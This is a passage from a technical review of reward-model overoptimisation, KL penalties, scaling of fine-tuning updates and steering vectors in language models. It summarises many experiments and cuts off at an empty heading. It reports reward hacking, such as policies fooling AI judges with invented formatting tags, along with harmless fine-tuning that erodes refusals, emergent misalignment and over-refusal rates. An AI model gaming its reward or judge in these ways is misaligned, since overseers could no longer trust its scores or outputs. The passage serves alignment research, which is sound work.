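reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b × ln d)

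The constants a and b differ between the two methods. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1), and past the peak more optimisation makes the replies worse. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they could withstand more optimisation. A larger policy started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

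"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that, across several KL penalty strengths, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting model. A stronger penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, much like stopping the run sooner. At a given divergence, it also raised the learned reward but not the gold reward, widening the gap between them. The researchers warned that the result might be sensitive to other training settings, and they left the penalty at zero in all their other reinforcement-learning experiments.

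*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on human preferences, with no separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the curve's decline is better established than its exact shape.

### What later experiments add

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they could not describe the relationship cleanly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposed a formula for it. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move K nats from its starting model, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(ln M, K). The ln M limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, and the best of n normally distributed values lies about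 √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. If the policy moves much further than ln M nats, it is choosing among replies that the data can't rank.

The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, learned reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest model without label noise, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, ln M explained 99.0%, and a linear function of M explained 57.1%. Under the proposed formula, increasing M from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the peak by only about a quarter. The experiments selected or reweighted replies from a fixed model and did not train a policy. The theory also assumes normally distributed rewards, which rules out outputs like the one with reward 30.

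In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) tested whether the reference policy matters or whether any pressure towards randomness would do. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which makes the best policy proportional to exp(r/α), where α is the weight of the bonus. This removes the factor π₀, so a flawed output is no longer penalised for being unlikely under the starting model. On a summarisation task, models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters all over-optimised at a learning rate that worked well with the KL penalty. At lower rates the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the smallest did equally well with no bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still failed to beat its starting point, though this may be due to chance because each configuration ran only once.

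In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared a KL penalty with no penalty and with their own method, gradient regularisation, which penalises solutions where a small change in the weights would change the reward sharply. They tuned the strength of each penalty separately. The first row of the table gives the share of replies that a language-model judge preferred to reference replies, and the other rows give accuracy on school mathematics problems.

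| Task and model size | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, exact checker, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, AI judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, AI judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the exact checker, the KL penalty lowered the small model's accuracy by about 8 points. With an AI judge it helped, and in the last row it prevented a collapse, although that row comes from single runs. Models trained without the penalty had learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented formatting tags. So the penalty's value depends on how easily the policy can exploit the reward. Ackermann and colleagues note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty for tasks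 with rule-based rewards, while the developers of Kimi kept it for stability.

Gradient regularisation has its own coefficient to tune. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method may favour a wrong answer if the reward model overrates a broad region instead of a narrow spike, though they saw no such case.

Another experiment tested reference resets, which replace π₀ with the current policy at regular intervals. According to the formula for the best policy, i rounds with coefficient β should produce the same policy as one round with β/i, because each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β). But in training, a 1-billion-parameter summariser won 78.1% of comparisons with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference, and no smaller β closed the gap. Real training can therefore produce a different policy from the one the formula gives for ideal training.

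### How heavy the tail of the error is

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when the KL penalty can be relied on in principle. They wrote the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error, and showed that the penalty's reliability depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than exp(−at) for every a > 0, and light-tailed otherwise.

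If the true utility V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper bound, then the best policy's true utility grows without limit as the penalty weight β approaches zero. For example, suppose V and X are both normal with variance 1, and the learned reward is U = V + X. Weighting by exp(U/β) raises the averages of V and X by 1/β each. At β = 1 the learned reward rises by 2 and the true utility by 1, and at β = 0.5 they rise by 4 and 2. In this example, half of the gain in learned reward comes from X, but weakening the penalty never lowers true utility.

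When errors in the learned reward are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high learned reward, arbitrarily small KL divergence and no more utility than the starting model. In the proof, each such policy raises the total probability of all outputs with reward above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, and the divergence is roughly (c/t) × ln of the factor by which those outputs became more likely. If c = 10 and the starting model's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, the divergence for the same gain in reward falls from about 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 to about 0.0003 at t = 1,000,000. If the chance is exp(−t) instead, the divergence is about 10 nats at both values. In the heavy-tailed case, the sum Z in the formula for the best policy is infinite at every β, so no setting of the coefficient defines a best policy.

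The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. A model that writes text of limited length also has finitely many outputs, so its rewards can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues therefore ask whether a heavy-tailed distribution describes the rewards well over the range they can reach.

They measured this on two openly available reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by the chat model Llama 7B. The rewards looked approximately normal, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier. However, a sample of 16,000 has only a 1.6% chance of containing an output as rare as the one in the worked example, so sampling is a weak test of the extremes.

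For that reason they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an algorithm designed to break chatbots' safety training. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model's probability of producing it was about exp(−1,340). Using it for 1% of replies would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is evidence against catastrophic errors in these two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

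When the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, the favourable theorem rules out the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption failed, and they give an example in which its failure is enough to cause such a fall. Let quality V be normal with variance 1, and let the error be normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. But the highest scores nearly all go to mediocre outputs with large errors, so selecting more strictly on the score brings average quality back to zero. In the more ordinary case that Gao and colleagues had in mind, longer answers are better throughout the training data, and the reward model may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

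### Proposed repairs

One group of fixes replaces the KL divergence with a measure that penalises concentrated changes more heavily, such as the Rényi divergence, whose order the developer chooses. Order 1 is the KL divergence, and order 2 is ln Σ π(x)²/π₀(x). In the worked example with reward 60 and β = 5, the flawed output gets 12% of the probability, but the KL divergence is 1.3 nats, slightly less than for best-of-10 sampling. The order-2 divergence of the same policy is 9.5. Capping it at 1.3 would hold the flawed output to 0.16% whatever its reward. At infinite order, the divergence depends only on the largest ratio π(x)/π₀(x), which operators can also cap directly at a value chosen on calibration cases.

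Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, proved that a cap on the Rényi divergence limits the gain in learned reward even under a broad class of heavy tails. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against rewards made heavy-tailed by raising them to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their sign. Under the KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the starting model. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it rose and levelled off. But they held β at 1, and the Rényi divergence never decreases with its order, so higher orders also meant stronger penalties, which may explain some of the benefit. They also say that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the experiment is a stress test.

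A bounded reward is a simpler protection, since it can't have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues caution that this can create a new error, because a trading agent whose profits are clipped gets the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

Early stopping ends training before quality declines, but the developer needs a second measure of quality to know when to stop. In the judge experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, the judge's score climbed steeply after true accuracy had peaked, so the score did not reveal the decline. The best stopping time can also differ between kinds of task. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on harder mathematics without regularisation, its accuracy between steps 250 and 1,000 rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest questions but fell from 39.0% to 37.6% on questions that it had initially answered correctly 20% to 40% of the time.

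*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that all such limits still optimise the faulty reward, only over a smaller region. It proposes correcting the reward instead. One way is to collect fresh human comparisons during training and refit the reward model. From their fitted curve, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance d into k such rounds would add b × d × ln k to the final gold reward. The calculation assumes that the constants stay the same in every round, and they did not test it.

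Another way is to combine several reward models in an ensemble. In the worked example, suppose that one of five models gives the flawed output a reward of 30 and the other four give it 1. The average is 6.8, and at β = 2 the flawed output's share drops from 66% to 0.002%. If all five learned the same mistake from the same data, the average stays at 30 and the share at 66%. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), cited by Aouad and colleagues, report in their subtitle that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

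## Scaling a fine-tuning update up or down

A KL penalty restrains a model while it trains. A developer can also let training finish and decide afterwards how much of the result to keep. Let θ₀ be the weights before fine-tuning and θ₁ the weights after it. The update is V = θ₁ − θ₀, which has one entry for every weight, and the developer runs the model with

θ(s) = θ₀ + sV

The update scale s is 0 for the starting model and 1 for the fine-tuned one. A value between them keeps part of the change, a value above 1 amplifies it, and a negative value moves the weights in the opposite direction. Trying ten values takes ten rounds of tests but only one training run. *Plato's Form* (2026), a paper on defending language models against hidden triggers, summarises earlier research in which updates behaved approximately linearly. In that research, adding two updates could combine skills, and subtracting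 one could suppress a skill with limited side effects.

### What the scale multiplies

A full update is as large as the model itself. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes it much smaller by freezing the starting weights and writing the change to each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = (α/r) × BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 pair has 65,536, or 256 times fewer. The pairs for the whole model make up an adapter. Because the adapter stays separate from the frozen weights, engineers can switch it off or multiply its update by s at any time.

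The fraction α/r also scales the update, and the developer fixes it before training. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a study of misbehaviour that models pick up in fine-tuning, one adapter has r = 1 and α = 256, which gives a scale of 256, and another has r = 32 and α = 64, which gives 2. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also uses r = 32 and α = 64, but with a variant of LoRA that divides α by √r instead of r, which gives about 11.3. An auditor therefore can't interpret a record of "s = 0.5" without the update that s multiplies.

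Scaling a fine-tuning update by a factor s changes the weights linearly, but the model's behaviour may not change linearly, because a network multiplies its layers together. Suppose the output is the product of two weights, and fine-tuning moves them from 1 and 1 to 3 and 0. The full update lowers the output from 1 to 0, but at s = 0.25 the weights are 1.5 and 0.75, and the output is 1.125. If a larger output were more dangerous, applying a quarter of the update would be more dangerous than applying none or all of it.

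### Directions for safety and danger

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, measured such curves on the chat models Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They got a safety direction by training each model on 10,000 human safety preferences, and two danger directions by training it on 3,000 harmful examples from each of two datasets. They then multiplied each update by s and added it to the starting weights. A separate reward model scored the replies to harmful questions, giving safer replies higher scores.

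Along both danger directions, the score fell as s rose on all three models. Along the safety direction, it rose on Qwen3 and Llama-3.1, but on Llama-2 it changed predictably only between s = 0 and about s = 0.6. Wang and colleagues explain that Llama-2 already scored above 6.0 and that their safety training failed to improve it. The paper's main text describes the relationship as monotone, and the exception appears only in an appendix.

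The same step in s also had very different effects across models. Based on the slopes in the paper, the steepest stretch on Llama-3.1 raised the safety score by about 0.53, between s = 0.3 and s = 0.5, while the steepest stretches on Qwen3 and Llama-2 raised it by 0.20 and 0.14. The curves plot only the safety score, so they don't show at which s a model starts refusing harmless requests or losing skills.

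### Choosing the scale by its cost

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, chose s by limiting how much ability the model could lose. They had found that adding noise to the activations of one layer could turn a model's refusals into harmful answers. They trained models for 20 steps to give their original safe replies despite such noise, then mixed the trained weights with the original ones, which is the same as scaling the update by s. They searched between 0 and 0.5 for the largest s that kept accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, within 5 percentage points of the original model's.

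| Model | Chosen s | Attack success under noise | CommonsenseQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.2 | 32% → 18% | 36% → 31% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.5 | 57% → 22% | 72% → 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.3 | 42% → 23% | 78% → 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.5 | 29% → 9% | 84% → 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2 | 40% → 19% | 68% → 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.1 | 35% → 28% | 78% → 78% |

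The same rule gave the two models scales that differ by a factor of five. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct had no measured loss of accuracy at the largest scale searched, so a larger one might also have passed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also lost no accuracy at 0.1, but the rule rejected every larger scale tested, so its accuracy presumably dropped sharply just above that point. With so little of the update applied, its attack success rate on AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, fell only from 45.5% to 44.5%.

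The rule limits one kind of performance loss and assumes that a larger s is safer. Gu and colleagues report attack success only at the chosen scales, so their results can't confirm that assumption. The test used to set the limit also didn't detect other losses. For example, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept its score on CommonsenseQA but dropped from 91% to 87% on school mathematics.

### How harmless training erodes refusals

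Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data is harmless. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their three models on 5,000 examples from Dolly or Alpaca, two collections of everyday instructions with answers. In all six runs, the weights moved steadily along the danger directions and hardly at all along the safety direction, while the safety score fell.

When Qwen3 was fine-tuned on Dolly, the score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0 as the drift grew from 0 to 6 units. The drift then slowed, but the score fell below 1.0. A developer who measured only the first part of this curve would have badly underestimated the later drop. Shrinking the finished update doesn't take the model back through the same stages, because training moves the weights along a curved path and changing s moves them along a straight line.

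Fine-tuning on more data did more harm. The final score was 3.8 with 3,000 Alpaca examples and −0.3 with 50,000. The choice of examples also mattered greatly. Wang and colleagues ranked examples by how strongly a single training step on each would push the weights towards danger rather than safety, then fine-tuned separate copies of a model on groups of 1,000. On Dolly, Qwen3 had an attack success rate of 71.3% after fine-tuning on the top-ranked group and 2.6% after fine-tuning on the bottom-ranked group. Two updates from the same dataset, with the same number of examples and training settings, can therefore need very different scales.

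One likely reason for the erosion is that safety training mainly shapes the first few words of a reply, according to earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite. Nearly all everyday training examples open with a helpful answer, so they can overwrite a habit of opening with a refusal. *HyperSafe* (2026) cites a case in which harmless LoRA fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses from under 5% to over 40%. But in *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) found the erosion inconsistent across datasets and training settings, so they mixed unsafe examples into their data to get a reliable test.

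### Narrow data and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, researchers first reported emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad behaviour in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, also misbehaves on unrelated questions. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives bad medical advice as another example of training data that can cause this. It measures the effect by sampling 50 answers to each of eight questions and counting the misaligned ones.

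When s varies, the measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on how a misaligned answer is defined. In "Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods", a judge model scores every answer for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned only if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. Suppose that 80 of 400 answers, or 20%, meet both conditions at s = 1. If a larger s makes half of those 80 answers incoherent, the rate falls to 10% even though the model has only become worse. A plot of emergent misalignment against s should therefore also show coherence.

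Setting s to 0 removes the misbehaviour along with everything else the model learned. Whether an intermediate value keeps the narrow skill without the broad misbehaviour depends on how much the two rely on the same weight changes, and testing this would require measuring both at each s. Researchers have instead tried to undo the damage with further training. "Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods" merged the harmful adapter into the model and trained a fresh adapter on good examples from the same area. The result is θ₀ + V₁ + V₂, where V₁ is the harmful update and V₂ is the repair. Scaling V₂ down would bring back the harmful model. "An Emergent Mirage" raises the question in its subtitle of whether emergent misalignment and its reversal are robust phenomena.

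### Repairing a model without shrinking the update

Refusals weakened by fine-tuning look easier to recover, and the repair need not shrink the fine-tuning update. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes a method that copies the direction associated with refusal from the original model into the fine-tuned weights. It improved safety on several fine-tuned models and preserved their specialist skills. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) tracked a different repair of Qwen 2.5 7B by comparing the model's errors on individual examples with those of the original at each step. By the third step, the correlation was 0.996 on harmful requests, but on ordinary instructions it had risen only from 0.014 to 0.460. Both results suggest that fine-tuning hides the original safety behaviour more than it destroys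 it, though a correlation between errors is only indirect evidence about what the model will answer.

*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) found less support for a universal fix. The corrections that different adapters needed were almost unrelated, so no single fixed direction could repair every adapter. The two findings may be compatible, since models fine-tuned from the same original may all keep its refusal direction even if each adapter damages them in its own way. The paper's repair computes a separate correction for each adapter, and it cut attack success from about 70% to about 13% while keeping about 88% of the adapters' knowledge. The paper also reports that training such a repair can satisfy the safety objective by collapsing all adapters onto one common point. The models would then be safe because they had lost their expertise, much as they would be at s = 0.

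### Shrinking only part of the update

A single scale shrinks the useful and harmful parts of an update equally. The method of Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, CSULoRA, scales them separately. It first estimates what safety training changed by subtracting the weights of the model before that training from the weights after it. It then splits the adapter's update in each layer into four blocks, depending on whether the block acts on the same inputs and produces the same outputs as that change. The block that matches in both respects stays as it is. Every other block b has its entries multiplied by

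1 / (1 + E(b)/E(ref))

Here E(b) is the sum of the block's squared entries, and E(ref) is the same sum for the matching block plus 5% of the total across all blocks. Suppose the matching block has a sum of 1 and the others have 1, 1 and 7. Then E(ref) is 1.5, and the other blocks' multipliers are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.18. A global s of 0.18 would shrink the largest block by the same factor, but it would also shrink the matching block, which the method leaves unchanged.

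The formula x = a/(1 + p) gives the value of x that minimises ½(x − a)² + ½px², where a is an entry of the original update and p is the penalty on keeping it. A larger penalty therefore shrinks the entry smoothly, but never quite to zero.

To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-it on 19,000 harmless examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples. They compared several repairs, including SafeLoRA and RESTA. SafeLoRA removes everything outside the estimated safety subspace, but only in layers selected by a threshold. RESTA adds a safety vector to the weights at a fixed scale, here 0.5. In the table, utility is accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and attack success is measured on AdvBench.

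| | Llama utility | Llama attack success | Gemma utility | Gemma attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 73.6% | 2.7% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 83.0% | 60.6% | 84.4% | 48.9% |
| SafeLoRA | 80.9% | 62.1% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| RESTA | 66.5% | 5.2% | 63.6% | 6.5% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2% | 1.7% | 85.8% | 1.4% |

The fixed safety vector restored most of the refusals but left both models worse at following instructions than before any fine-tuning. SafeLoRA worked on Gemma but failed on Llama at the same threshold, so that setting did not carry over either. CSULoRA did well on both models, though it lowered Llama's utility by 3.8 points.

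These figures are somewhat biased towards the new method. The researchers left the competing methods at their default settings, so a different scale for the safety vector might have worked better. They also did not test the obvious comparison, an ordinary adapter with s below 1. They measured attack success by searching the replies for typical refusal phrases, which doesn't distinguish harmful answers from useless ones.

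### A different scale for every prompt

*CLEAR* (2026) describes a way to vary the scale from one request to the next. Its adapter is itself a repair, trained only on unsafe prompts paired with safe replies. Before the model answers, a small network called a gate takes the model's activations on the prompt and outputs a number g between 0 and 1. Each adapted layer then uses the weights W + gΔW for the whole reply. For a harmless prompt, g should be near 0, which leaves the original model almost unchanged.

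The experimenters compared this with keeping the same kind of adapter always on, which is equivalent to setting s = 1 for every prompt. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests. The over-refusal rate is measured on the safe prompts in XSTest, which resemble unsafe ones.

| Model and method | HarmBench attack success | Over-refusal | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, original | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% |
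| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adapter always on | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gated | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, original | 9.5% | 4.8% | 46.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, adapter always on | 1.0% | 4.4% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, gated | 0.0% | 9.6% | 41.6% |

On Llama, the gate recovered most of the mathematical performance lost with the permanent adapter. On Gemma, it recovered less than half, and over-refusal doubled. The experiment has the same gap as the CSULoRA tests because it ran the permanent adapter only at full strength. No one has ruled out that an adapter fixed at s = 0.5 would have kept more of the mathematical performance and still refused most harmful requests.

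Safety now depends on how well the gate tells unsafe prompts from safe ones. In tests on four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the chance that the gate ranked a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one rose from 78% for the smallest model, with half a billion weights, to 96% for the largest, with 7 billion. An unsafe prompt that gets a low g bypasses most of the protection. The gate also sets g once, from the prompt alone, so it can't respond if the reply becomes harmful.

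### Steering while the model learns

All the methods so far correct an existing update, whereas preventative steering is meant to keep the unwanted part from forming. It uses a steering vector, a direction in the activations associated with a trait such as sycophancy. Developers normally subtract this vector while the model answers users. In preventative steering, they add c times the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, so that the weights don't have to learn the trait.

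Suppose a model's activations are at 1 along the trait's direction, and the fine-tuning examples call for 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the activations reach 5. If the developer adds a vector of size 3 along that direction during training, the weights have to supply only 1 more, and the activations are at 2 once the vector is removed. With a vector of size 4, the weights learn none of the trait, and with a larger one, they learn to reduce the activations along that direction. The coefficient c, which sets the vector's size, therefore controls how much of the update along the trait's direction the model learns.

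Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced this technique in their 2025 paper on persona vectors, which are directions that correspond to character traits. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), they tested it while teaching a model new facts and looked for side effects when the training data were benign. They recommended it because it preserved accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. According to *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026), earlier checks of that recommendation had measured only capability, so the method's effect on refusals was unknown.

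Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on data that encouraged either sycophancy or hallucination (made-up facts). They raised c from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. At each step they measured the trait, general ability, and safety on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and on the unsafe prompts in XSTest.

With the hallucination vector, refusals changed far more than the trait did:

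| Model | HarmBench attack success, c = 0 → 3 | Hallucination at c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |

Most of the drop in attack success had occurred by c = 1.25, where all three models still hallucinated more than 96% of the time. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points within any sweep, so the earlier checks would have missed the change. The side effect was welcome in this case, but it was smaller on XSTest, where compliance with unsafe prompts levelled off at 25–30% on the smaller Qwen model and 37–43% on the larger one, while the other two measures approached zero.

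On Llama, attack success fell to a minimum of 14.5% at c = 2.25, then rose to 22.0% at c = 3. The percentages fit a test of 159 prompts, in which case harmful answers rose from 23 to 35. If the true success rate were the same at both values, two separate samples of that size would still differ this much about 8% of the time. The lowest of 13 measurements is also likely to be low partly by chance, and each point comes from a single fine-tuning run. The rise is a good reason to test more values of c on Llama, but it is weak evidence that too much steering makes harmful answers more common again.

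Steering against sycophancy reduced it more, to 27.9% on Llama, but the safety tests gave conflicting results on side effects. On Llama, HarmBench attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, probably only six more answers, while XSTest compliance fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On the larger Qwen model, HarmBench attack success was unchanged at 48%, StrongREJECT fell from 67% to 61%, and XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues call the shifts from this vector small, but the XSTest rise on Qwen is 17 points. A developer who ran only StrongREJECT would have concluded that steering made Qwen safer.

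Before any steering (c = 0), HarmBench attack success on Llama was 8% after fine-tuning on the sycophancy data and 61% after fine-tuning on the hallucination data, and both Qwen models showed similar gaps. Tang and colleagues suspect that the hallucination data eroded refusals and that much of the vector's effect was to counteract this erosion. They measured safety only on fine-tuned models, so we can't tell from their experiment how close the steered models came to the original models' refusal rates.

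## The strength of a steering vector

Preventative steering adds a vector during training and removes it afterwards. More often, developers leave the weights unchanged and add the vector while the model answers, so they can change the steering coefficient c from one reply to the next. The effect of a given c depends on how they built the vector, which layer they add it to, and how large the vector is compared with that layer's activations.

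### Building and applying the vector

The standard recipe, Contrastive Activation Addition, starts from questions with two opposed answers. For sycophancy, the question might include the user's opinion, with one answer that agrees and one that holds to the contrary view. The software runs the model on the question followed by the first answer and records the activations at one layer, at the position of the answer. It does the same with the second answer and subtracts. The steering vector is the average difference over all N questions:

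v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺(i) − h⁻(i))

Both answers follow the same question, so the subtraction removes most of what the activations encode about its topic, and averaging cancels the quirks of individual questions. A few hundred questions are usually enough. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built vectors for 36 behaviours of the chat model Llama 2 7B. For most behaviours, the vector from 150 questions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 questions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

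The developer then has to choose a layer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) studied seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It first tested every layer with coefficients of +1 and −1 to find where the two results differed most, then tested nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at each of nine layers around that point. The best layers were between the 11th and the 16th in the three models with 32 layers, and between the 17th and the 19th in Qwen2.5, which has 28.

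For each token of the reply, the layers up to the chosen one work as usual. The software then adds c·v to that layer's activations, and the later layers continue from the changed values. A positive c pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative c pushes it away.

### Why a coefficient does not transfer

The coefficient c multiplies v, so its meaning depends on how v is scaled. If v is the raw average difference, c = 1 moves the average activation for the opposed answers exactly onto the average for the matching answers. If a developer first rescales v to length 1, c is the distance the activation moves. Typical activations are much longer in some layers and models than in others, so the same c can be a large relative change in one and a small change in another.

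Raj therefore also reports a relative strength:

η = |c| × (length of v) / r

Here r is the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer. Suppose v has length 5 and c is 2 in two different models. If the first model's activations have an average length of 50, η is 0.2, so the added vector is a fifth of that length. If the second model's activations have an average length of 200, η is 0.05. A developer who copied the coefficient from the first model to the second would therefore apply a quarter of the relative strength.

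Matching η doesn't guarantee the same effect either. An activation in these models is a list of about 4,000 numbers, and the later layers can respond strongly to a small change in one direction and hardly at all to a large change in another. Raj concludes that developers still have to choose the layer and the coefficient separately for each model.

### Preference and utility on one scale

The curves that Xu and colleagues found, with the leaning towards a concept levelling off and the ability to answer falling on both sides of zero, plot two quantities on the same scale. For each prompt, they prepared two acceptable answers that differ only in the target concept, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. If the model gives these answers the probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

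preference = ln(P₊ / P₋)

utility = ln((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Preference and utility are both log-odds, so an increase of 1 in either multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Preference compares the two answers with each other, while utility compares the pair with everything else the model might write, including nonsense.

Suppose the unsteered model gives the favourable review a probability of 3% and the unfavourable one 1%, both far higher than any real review would have. Its preference is 1.1 and its utility is −3.2. Steering lowers the probabilities to 0.9% and 0.1%, which raises preference to 2.2 and lowers utility to −4.6. The odds of the favourable review over the unfavourable one have tripled, but the model is less than a third as likely to write the favourable one as before.

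This measure of utility is strict. A model loses utility if it writes an equally good review in different words, although its user would notice no harm.

Xu and colleagues explain the loss by the range of activations that a model meets in training. Ordinary inputs produce activations in only a small region of the possible space, and training adjusts the later layers to handle that region. A small push along v keeps the activations close to it. A large push gives the later layers inputs unlike any they have processed before, and their output becomes unreliable. To turn this into a formula, they define a validity factor

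D(c) = (1 + (c − c₀)²/L)^(−q)

The factor is 1 at c₀, the point where the line of steered activations crosses the normal region. L sets how far the push can go before validity drops, and q sets how steeply it drops. The two measured quantities are then

preference = (g × c + p₀) × D(c) + constant

utility = u₀ × D(c) + another constant

g measures how closely v matches the model's direction for the concept. Steering towards a concept hardly moves the activations along the direction associated with utility, so c affects utility only through D.

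Safety depends heavily on the exponent q. The table assumes that g = 1, L = 16, and c₀, p₀ and the constants are all zero.

| c | Validity, q = 0.5 | Preference, q = 0.5 | Validity, q = 1 | Preference, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.79 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 2.83 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 3.58 | 0.20 | 1.60 |
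| 16 | 0.24 | 3.88 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

With q = 0.5, preference rises and then levels off near 4. With q = 1, it peaks at c = 4, and by c = 16 it has fallen back to its value at c = 1 and almost no validity remains. The two curves look much alike up to c = 2, so tests at low strength can't show whether stronger steering would bring the unwanted behaviour back.

The formulas fit the measured curves closely, explaining more than 95% of the variation in most combinations of model, task and method, and 83% in the worst. However, the preference formula has nine adjustable constants, because the researchers fitted c₀, L and q separately for positive and negative coefficients. A formula with that many constants can fit most smooth curves, so a good fit is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the explanation behind it.

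Xu and colleagues also found that the average difference is a fairly weak steering vector. On a test of psychopathic personality traits where the unsteered models scored 50%, it raised the score to 53% on Gemma-2-9B and 55% on Qwen-2.5-7B. Vectors they trained to make the desired answers more likely reached 97% on both models. Results from the averaging method may therefore understate what steering can do.

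### How far steering goes before ability falls

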